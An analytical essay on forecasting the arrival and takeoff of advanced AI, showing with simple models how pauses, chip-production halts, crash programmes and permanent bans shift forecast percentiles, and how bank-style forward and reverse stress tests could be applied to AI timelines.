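*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Each scenario lists its assumptions, and the paper includes projections of training compute and research automation that the think tank calls directional. The scenarios are meant to help policymakers test their plans against very different futures, which doesn't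 require probabilities.

A modeller can use a scenario's assumptions to build a distribution. In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of good data, investors lose interest and progress flattens by late 2026. A last enormous training run then either fails, and an AI winter follows, or succeeds in mid-2027, and progress resumes. These endings describe a long stall and a short one with the same cause, and a modeller could include both in a mixture by giving each a weight.

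Without a probability for each scenario, the set has no median or 90th percentile, and evidence can't shift it. For example, METR's time horizons were still growing quickly in November 2026, contrary to the Plateau scenario. If a forecaster had given Plateau a 20% probability and judged that growth four times as likely under the other scenarios, Plateau's probability would have fallen to about 6%.

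If the five scenarios were treated as equally likely, their probabilities would depend on how the think tank divided possible futures into scenarios. If it had published the two endings of Take-off, its fastest scenario, as separate scenarios, their combined probability would have been a third instead of a fifth.

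## What shocks do to arrival dates and to the length of takeoff

Every method of generating shocks produces a new distribution of arrival dates. A simple model is enough to show the main pattern. Suppose we add shocks to the illustrative forecast at a rate of 5% a year, and each one stops progress for two years on average. No new shock can occur while progress is stopped.

| Length of run without shocks | Chance of at least one shock | Average delay, all runs | Average delay, runs with a shock |
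|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 8% | 0.16 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 years | 18% | 0.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 1.0 year | 2.5 years |

A slow run is more likely to be hit by a shock because it lasts longer. Shocks lengthen each run by 10% on average, which adds two months to the 1.6-year run and a year to the 10-year run.

The percentiles of the whole forecast don't move by exactly these averages. In the earlier example of two-year pauses at a constant 5% a year, the 10th percentile moved by only two weeks, although the 1.6-year run loses two months on average. That average combines many runs that lose nothing with a few that lose two years. Those few drop out of the earliest 10%, and runs that would have arrived just after 1.6 years take their place. The 90th percentile moved by 14 months, slightly more than the 10-year run's average loss, because runs of eight or nine years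 are common and a single pause delays them past ten years.

### Shocks during an interruption

The average arrival time depends on whether a new shock can strike while an earlier one is still in force. Let T be the length of the run without shocks, h the hazard rate and m the average delay per shock. If shocks strike only while progress is running, a run meets hT of them on average, and the average arrival time is:

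T + hTm = T(1 + hm)

If shocks can also strike during interruptions, and their delays add up, the exposure is the whole waiting time, A. The run then meets hA shocks on average, so A = T + hmA, which gives:

A = T/(1 − hm)

With h at 5% a year and m at 2 years, hm is 0.1. The 4-year run takes 4.40 years by the first formula and 4.44 by the second, a difference of 16 days, so the choice of formula hardly matters when shocks are rare. The gap widens when shocks are common or long. At 25% a year, the run takes 6 years by the first formula and 8 by the second. At 50% a year, the second formula has no finite answer, because on average one more shock arrives during each interruption.

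### Why delays can't make an early date more likely

Each run of the forecast can be paired with a run that has the same growth rate and the same requirement but no shocks. If shocks can only delay progress, the run with shocks never arrives before the one without. The share of runs that arrive by any given date is therefore no larger with shocks than without them. Statisticians call this relationship first-order stochastic dominance.

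The argument holds regardless of how often shocks come, how long they last or whether they cluster. It also holds if progress rebounds after a halt, as long as it doesn't get ahead of where it would have been without the halt. Modellers can therefore use the argument to check a simulation. If they add pure delays, keep the other random draws the same and see the 10th percentile arrival date move earlier, the code has a bug.

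A forecast with delays can still give earlier dates than a published one if the modeller has also changed the base path. Raising the growth rate from fourfold to 4.4-fold, to account for disruptions already in the historical trend, makes the fastest runs faster. Each run's shock-free twin uses the higher rate too, so the shocks still delay every run relative to its twin.

### Shocks that speed up progress

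Some shocks, such as a government crash programme, could bring the milestone forward. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists a Manhattan project to win a race with China among proposed plans. In the scenario AI 2027, China's government merges its AI projects and prioritises acquiring compute by mid-2026. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened. One missed prediction is little evidence about how likely a crash programme is in the next ten years, so any rate for such programmes is a judgement.

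Suppose crash programmes have a 5% chance of starting each year and double the speed of progress for two years. A programme brings the milestone forward by two years if at least four years of progress remain, and by half the remaining time if less remains. One that starts six months before the milestone would otherwise have arrived therefore brings it forward by three months.

This moves the 10th percentile about 3 weeks earlier, the median 2.5 months earlier and the 90th percentile 8 months earlier. The late tail again moves most, because a long run leaves more time for a programme to begin and more work for it to speed up. The chance of arrival within 1.6 years also rises from 10% to 11%, which delays alone could not cause. The true effect on early dates is probably smaller, since a government would need months to gather chips and staff.

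If the model includes both crash programmes and two-year halts, each at 5% a year, their effects roughly add. The 10th percentile moves a week or two earlier and the 90th about six months later, so the forecast widens at both ends. A single war could also both slow AI progress, by cutting off chips from Taiwan, and speed it up, by persuading governments to fund a crash programme. A modeller should then apply both effects in the same run, because treating them as independent would miss how far they cancel out.

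### Shocks that end progress for good

Some interruptions might never end. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, would pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. But Rodriguez and Cox point out that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

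If one shock in ten stops progress permanently, permanent stops occur at a rate of 0.5% a year. The milestone then never arrives in 0.8% of runs that would take 1.6 years without shocks, 2% of 4-year runs and 5% of 10-year runs. Across all runs, the share is about 2.5%. Compared with the case where every shock is a two-year halt, the median arrival is only about a week later, but the 90th percentile rises from 11.2 years to about 12.1.

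If permanent stoppages keep some runs from ever reaching the milestone, the mean arrival date doesn't exist. Averaging only the runs that do arrive is misleading, because permanent stoppages remove slow runs more often than fast ones. If they were the only shocks in the model, the average among the remaining runs would fall from 5.17 years to 5.08, even though stoppages never make a run arrive sooner. A forecaster can avoid this by stating the chance that the milestone never arrives and calculating percentiles over all runs, with "never" counted as later than any date. If more than 10% of runs never arrive, the 90th percentile is "never".

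Forecasts are also more useful when they separate "never" from "very late". Kokotajlo's 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050 covers both, so a reader can't tell how much of it is for a permanent halt.

### Five methods with the same average delay

Two-year halts at 5% a year delay the illustrative forecast by 6.2 months on average. The table compares five ways of adding that same average delay:

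- The uniform shift adds 6.2 months to every run.
- Independent halts last two years each and come at 5% a year.
- Clustered halts also last two years, but each triggers half a further halt on average, so only 2.5% a year begin independently.
- Heavy-tailed halts come at 5% a year and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, a minimum of 8 months and a mean of two years.
- The mixture gives every run a 20% chance of a 2.6-year delay.

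| Method | Runs delayed | 10th percentile (1.6 years) | Median (4 years) | 90th percentile (10 years) | Chance of more than 20 years (1.2% without shocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 100% | +6 months | +6 months | +6 months | 1.3% |
| Independent halts | 21% | +2 weeks | +4 months | +14 months | 1.8% |
| Clustered halts | 12% | +1 week | +2.5 months | +16 months | 2.2% |
| Heavy-tailed halts | 21% | +2 weeks | +3 months | +13 months | 2.0% |
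| Two-scenario mixture | 20% | +2 months | +8 months | +8 months | 1.4% |

The methods differ mainly in whether they account for exposure. The uniform shift and the mixture don't, so they delay early dates too much and late dates too little, like the flat weight in the Taiwan example. The mixture moves the median by more than the average delay because arrivals are most common after about 2.4 years, and a 2.6-year delay pushes many of those runs past four years.

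The three methods that account for exposure give similar results. Clustering puts the same number of halts into fewer runs, which makes the median earlier and the late tail longer. Heavy-tailed halts move the 90th percentile slightly less than fixed two-year halts do, because half of them last less than 13 months and the two-year mean depends on a few very long ones. Those long halts matter much further into the tail, where the chance of waiting more than a century is about 1 in 6,000 with heavy-tailed halts and less than 1 in 100,000 with fixed ones.

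Uncertainty about the hazard rate matters more than the choice among these three. AI's own record gives a 90% interval of 0.01% to 13% a year. Across that range, two-year halts would delay a 10-year run by an average of between less than a day and 2.6 years.

### How often shocks hit a takeoff

Takeoff duration needs a separate calculation because takeoff is usually much shorter than the wait before it, so a shock has less time to strike. If the chance of a shock is 5% a year, only 5% of one-year takeoffs are hit, but a two-year halt would make those takeoffs three times as long. The average rises only from 12 months to a little over 13, and almost none of the runs take the average time.

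A takeoff forecast with a short median can still have a long tail. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which matches top human experts, have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The chance of a shock during takeoff is 4–7% if takeoff lasts as long as the medians, but 16–54% if it lasts as long as the 90th percentiles. Shocks therefore matter as much for the slowest takeoffs as they do for arrival dates.

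### Halting research while chips accumulate

A shock that ends before the takeoff begins can still change how long the takeoff lasts. During a ban on training stronger models, companies might keep installing chips. When the ban ended, research would restart with far more compute than it would otherwise have had at that level of capability.

Gan models this for a takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI that would normally last 18 months. Compute doubles every six months whether or not research is paused, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed. Research at a given capability therefore runs twice as fast for each year of pause. If research stops for d months just as AI reaches the Automated Coder, the takeoff that follows lasts:

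(12/ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months

The factor 2^1.5 is the growth in research capacity over a normal 18-month takeoff, and 2^(−d/12) reflects the head start from the accumulated chips.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Time from start of pause to TED-AI | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
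| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays TED-AI by only about five months. The delay would be a full year if the inputs to research also stopped growing. The pause never makes TED-AI arrive sooner, because at any date the paused project has the same compute as an otherwise identical project that didn't pause, but less capable models.

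A pause in research just before the Automated Coder exists delays that milestone and shortens the takeoff. A pause just after it lengthens the takeoff in calendar time, even though the period of active research is short.

A laboratory could also choose not to use the extra chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that after a one-year pause, a laboratory that normally spends half its compute on capability research could follow its original 18-month path with one eighth of its compute. The rest could go to safety research or customers. Whether a pause leads to a faster takeoff therefore depends on the rules in force when it ends and on how much the laboratory fears its rivals.

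*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a more extreme case. Plan A is a deal under which software progress pauses from about 2030 while compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. From this, the piece calculates that an explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

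The direction is plausible, but the one-day figure is a long extrapolation from the estimate. It applies the same factor of five to each of four successive tenfold increases, and it leaves out steps that extra chips may not shorten much, such as waiting for one training run to finish before the next begins.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports that technologies have rarely caught up after a pause. Land speed records partly caught up, but the gain did not last. The US Navy showed something similar between the world wars, but the navies of other great powers did not. The discussion covers technologies that people put very little effort into during the pause, so an AI pause would be different if companies kept building data centres. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open whether capabilities would resume their old rate of growth after a pause or return to where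 they would have been without it.

Gan's result also depends on investors still paying for chips that companies can't use to train better models. They might keep paying if existing models earn enough from customers. But if they expected the ban to last, they might cut back, and the takeoff after the pause would be closer to its normal length.

### Halting chip production

A halt to chip production has the opposite effect, because research continues with less compute than expected. In Gan's equations, if compute stopped growing for good when AI reached the Automated Coder, the takeoff would last 32 months instead of 18. If it stopped growing a year earlier, the takeoff would last more than five years, because research would run at half its expected speed from the start.

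A temporary halt to chip production falls in between. If production stopped for two years when the Automated Coder arrived and then returned to its old growth rate, the takeoff would last about 30 months. TED-AI would arrive about a year later than without the halt, almost the same delay as from a two-year halt to research. However, the chip halt would produce a slow takeoff, while the research halt would produce a two-year wait followed by six months of rapid progress.

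Forethought suggests that countries could deliberately bring about the slower pattern with a treaty that bans new chip production and lets software advance gradually, which would avoid the stock of unused chips. However, progress through software may make AI harder to understand than progress through larger models would, and secret projects can copy software more easily than hardware.

Shocks can also change how arrival dates relate to the length of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, early arrival usually goes with fast takeoff, partly because the same parameters strengthen automation before and after the first milestone. The AI Futures Project found that 17% of all runs had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in the fast takeoff of its earlier model for AI 2027, compared with 35% of runs with a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo doubted the correlation because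 he suspected that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, given how much compute would have accumulated by then.

Research halts would support Kokotajlo's suspicion, since they produce runs with late arrival and a short takeoff. Chip halts would strengthen the model's correlation by producing runs with late arrival and a long takeoff. A modeller who draws the arrival date and the takeoff duration separately can't represent either effect. The date and duration should come from the same run, with the stock of chips tracked separately from the quality of algorithms.

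According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of Gan's 18-month example, starting restrictions earlier delays the Automated Coder but adds less time to the takeoff. The piece also describes unused compute as a bigger problem for international agreements than for domestic rules, because a domestic slowdown could probably last only about a year before China caught up.

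### Ord's broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates for AI's arrival, rather than expect it soon or expect it late. His main reason is that well-informed experts still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of those experts also have wide distributions. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years away.

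Shocks explain very little of that width. Two-year halts with a 5% chance of starting each year widen the illustrative forecast's 80% interval from 8.4 years to about 9.5. Most of the uncertainty in a forecast like Ord's comes from not knowing how hard the problem is, and shocks could produce a range of a century only if the interruptions were extremely long. Ord's dates are also an overall judgement that may already allow for shocks.

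Ord points out that the longer AI takes, the more the world will have changed when it arrives. By 2035, China might have invaded Taiwan, a burst investment bubble might have removed today's leading companies, and export controls might have helped China build a strong chip industry of its own. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one shock is 14% over 3 years and 45% over the 12 years to his median. Some shocks might not delay AI but could still change who builds it and which governments can regulate it. A forecast that records only delays would miss these effects, so it is worth recording which shocks occurred in each run as well as when the run ended.

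Ord recommends preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He also recommends still starting projects that take five or ten years to produce results. Adding delays to the forecast gives little reason to relax preparations for early arrival, because with two-year halts, the chance that the illustrative milestone arrives within 1.6 years falls only from 10% to 9.4%.

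## Testing a forecast against chosen shocks without probabilities

The hazard rate of 5% a year in many of these examples is an assumption, and AI's record is too short to show whether 1% or 10% would be better. A stress test doesn't need a hazard rate. The tester chooses a shock, assumes it happens and works out the damage. Bank supervisors use this method to check whether banks could survive a crisis.

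### How supervisors test banks

In a standard test, the supervisor writes a severe but plausible scenario, applies it to every bank and measures the same quantity at each, usually the capital ratio. This ratio compares a bank's own funds with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily. The bank's own funds absorb losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) examined how 32 large American banks would fare in a recession, without giving the recession a probability. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The banks lose nearly $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio drops from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Every bank stays above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

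The cause of the recession matters little for that test, but an AI forecaster needs to know whether chips stop arriving. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) is more useful here. It examines how banks, investment funds and other firms react to one another in a crisis that begins with geopolitical tension. Trade breaks up, energy prices rise and hardware components run short. The shortage and the energy prices make AI more expensive to use and slow the development of new models. British technology shares fall by 50%. British GDP falls by 4% and is still 2% below its starting point after five years.

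The exercise is due to end in 2027, so there are no results yet. The scenario also gives no figure for how much AI development slows, so a forecaster would have to supply one. If effective compute grew at half speed for two years and at three-quarters speed for the next three, the median run of the illustrative forecast would arrive after 5.75 years instead of 4.

Most other work by financial authorities concerns the damage that AI could do to finance:

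- Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank planned to simulate an AI shock, amid fears of mass job losses.
- Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) lists AI turmoil as an option for the next system-wide exercise. Officials worry about a burst valuation bubble and about trading agents that all react to a crisis in the same way.
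- Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) says that the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services.

Financial trouble can also slow AI development. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. If investors stopped buying those bonds, compute would grow more slowly even if every chip factory kept working. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the way companies finance AI makes stress more likely to spread, and that several weaknesses could cause trouble at once. A useful AI scenario might therefore combine a chip shortage with a bond market in which AI companies can't borrow.

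### A forward test: two years without new chips

A forecaster can test the illustrative forecast in the same way. Suppose that supplies of new AI chips stop one year from now and resume two years later. The test also needs some fixed assumptions:

- Existing chips keep working throughout the halt.
- The number of chips then grows at its old rate, without catching up.
- Chips normally provide half of the growth in effective compute (in logarithms), and better algorithms provide the other half. This is close to the split implied by the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use.

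The result depends on what happens to algorithms while companies have no new chips for experiments:

| Progress in algorithms during the halt | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of arrival within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt in chips | 1.6 years | 4.0 years | 10.0 years | 50% |
| Old pace | 2.2 years | 5.0 years | 11.0 years | 34% |
| Half the old pace | 3.1 years | 5.5 years | 11.5 years | 26% |
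| None | 3.6 years | 6.0 years | 12.0 years | 17% |

The halt moves the median by one to two years. Random two-year halts at 5% a year moved it by only about four months, because most runs had none. This halt affects every run except the roughly 3% that finish in the first year.

Which of the last three rows is most realistic depends on how well research labour can replace compute. A tester who reported only one row would hide an assumption that matters as much as the shock.

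The table also has no pass mark. A bank passes if its capital ratio stays above the minimum, but whether an arrival date is good or bad depends on somebody's plans. Suppose a government needs three years to write and test safety rules. Without a shock, the milestone has a 34% chance of arriving before the rules are ready. The chip halt cuts this to 17% if algorithms keep improving at their old pace. A crash programme that starts now and doubles the speed of progress for two years raises it to 62%. The crash programme is therefore the adverse scenario for this government, while a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres should worry more about the chip halt. Similarly, some companies gain in the Bank of England's scenario, in which the shares of British energy companies rise by 20%.

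### A reverse test: what would double the median?

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and works back to what could cause it. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), legally requires banks to do this. Its *Reverse Stress Testing* rule says a bank must identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and, if the risk of failure is unacceptably high, act to reduce it. The PRA defines failure as the point where the market loses confidence in a bank and the bank can no longer do business, which may come well before its money runs out.

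The European Central Bank ran an exercise of this kind in 2026. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* required each of 110 banks to invent a geopolitical crisis that would lower its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. About a quarter chose a conflict in the Middle East, and tension in the Taiwan Strait was another common choice.

For the illustrative forecast, let failure mean that the median moves from 4 years to 8. By the usual delay formulas, any one of these shocks would be enough:

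- **A complete halt:** growth in effective compute stops for four years.
- **A lasting slowdown:** effective compute grows at half speed from now until the milestone arrives.
- **A sudden loss:** 99.6% of effective compute disappears, and growth resumes at once. Only 1/256 of the stock is left, and regaining the rest takes four years of fourfold growth.

No known event has caused a sudden loss close to this size. The worst disaster in Barro's data cut a country's output by 64%, and the same percentage loss of effective compute would cause a delay of only 9 months. Because algorithms survive in many copies, a loss this large would require destroying almost every AI chip in the world. A nuclear war might do that, but fourfold growth would not resume immediately afterward.

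The ECB found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same share of capital. It points out that such a bank may be very safe, or its model may not respond enough to the scenario. The second explanation is more likely for the illustrative forecast's extreme answer, because the formula assumes that factories, power supplies and investors are all unharmed. The loss needed also depends on the shape of growth. On a hyperbolic path with φ = 0.5 and 4 years left before the formula breaks down, a 75% loss is enough for a four-year delay.

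A four-year halt is easier to imagine, though nothing like it has happened to AI. One estimate is that other chip makers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, less than half the length of such a halt. Most wars between states end within two years. An international ban could last long enough if governments kept renewing it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, but the pause would begin in 2035, after the median run has reached the milestone.

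The lasting slowdown has the most plausible causes. If the number of AI chips never grew again and algorithms kept their old pace, effective compute would grow at exactly half speed. A war over Taiwan that began now would have at least this effect if it led to 15 years of very low chip production, which is the pessimistic estimate. Even without a war, a return to the pace before April 2024 would almost double the median on the scale used by Ho and colleagues.

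The later a slowdown begins, the deeper it has to be to delay the median run to 8 years. Growth would have to fall to a third of its normal speed if the slowdown began after two years, and to a fifth if it began after three. Shocks can also combine to cause this delay, for example if a war stopped growth for two years and a recession then halved it for four.

### The case for leaving out probabilities

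For many shocks there are too few past events to estimate a probability, and a forecaster who picks a rate anyway may give readers false confidence in the resulting percentiles. A stress test also depends on assumptions, but readers can see the shock and judge it.

Decision-makers may not need to know how likely a shock is. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They suggest looking instead for plans that can survive shocks and adapt to surprises. In their view, preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

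They also suggest choosing in advance which observations should prompt a change of plan, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines. The first could happen soon, since the best models can already complete some week-long tasks.

### The case against

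Without probabilities, nobody can rank the scenarios. The 99.6% loss and the lasting slowdown both move the median to 8 years, but it would be foolish to spend equally on preparing for them. A peace treaty between China and Taiwan would not change the results of the chip halt scenario, even if it made a halt less likely.

Choosing a robust plan, meaning one that works in every listed scenario, still requires a judgement about probability. Suppose a government can choose between basic safety rules that take 18 months to prepare and much better ones that take three years. In the median run, the milestone arrives after 4 years without a shock, 5 or 6 years with the chip halt, and 2 years with the crash programme. The basic rules are ready in time in all three cases, but the better rules are too late in the crash programme. A government that wants a robust plan will therefore choose the basic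 rules if its list includes a crash programme, and the better rules if it doesn't. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether a crash programme is likely enough to include.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains how the Centre for Future Generations built its five AI scenarios, and shows how such judgements affect the choice of scenarios. The think tank started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers, then discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out a US-China AI arms race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This amounts to giving that future a probability close to zero.

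The longer list of 25 factors included two shocks that matter a great deal for a takeoff forecast, a global economic crisis and the loss of Taiwanese chips. CFG left both out of the final nine, classing them as upstream causes that act through other factors. That is reasonable for policy scenarios, but anyone using the set to stress-test a forecast would have to put both shocks back.

Supervisors also consider likelihood. The PRA tells banks to assess the likelihood of the circumstances behind a failure. The ECB chose its 3-point target based on past crises, in which the typical banking sector that lost capital lost about 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year.

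A reverse test can also reduce how precisely a forecaster has to estimate a shock's probability. Suppose a permanent ban on AI development might begin today, and 83% of runs without the ban reach the milestone within 8 years. If the ban has probability p, the share falls to 0.83 × (1 − p), which is 50% when p is about 40%. The forecaster only has to judge whether the chance of such a ban is above or below 40%, which is much easier than choosing between 1% and 3%. Almost everyone would say it is below, so this ban alone should not move the median to 8 years.

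### How stress tests have failed

The stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis gave little warning of it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, concluded in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) that the crisis was far more severe in many respects than the tests had indicated. The losses in the tests were not large compared with the banks' capital or with what the banks later lost. The Basel Committee also found that the tests had underestimated how long a crisis could last and had not added up risks across each bank.

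Underestimating how long a shock lasts would be an especially serious mistake in an AI forecast, because long halts cause most of the delay. A forecaster who tested only a six-month chip shortage, because the last shortage barely slowed AI, would repeat the banks' error.

Even a severe scenario can give a reassuring result if the model is wrong. In 2025, the Federal Reserve's bank stress test showed a smaller fall in capital than in previous years. regreport.info's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) reports that the Fed attributed this partly to unintended volatility in its models. The fall was smaller still in 2026, despite higher loan losses, partly because banks had recently earned more interest and the Fed's models project higher income in a recession when recent income has been strong. A takeoff model fitted to a boom in AI investment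 has a similar weakness if it assumes that growth returns to the boom's pace after every shock.

Testers can also be too optimistic about how people will respond. In the ECB's exercise, 40% of banks planned to sell loans or other assets in a crisis, and the ECB warned that such sales may work less well if many banks sell at once. AI companies would have the same problem in a blockade of Taiwan if they all planned to buy chips from the same few remaining factories.

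Sarma and colleagues want independent organisations to stress-test the takeoff models that influence policy and investment. The testers would challenge the main assumptions, show how much the results depend on them and compare past predictions with what happened. A good place to start would be the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model, under which the pace that METR reported in November looked very unlikely. A stress test in August could have assumed that pace anyway and shown how much earlier the model's milestones would arrive.
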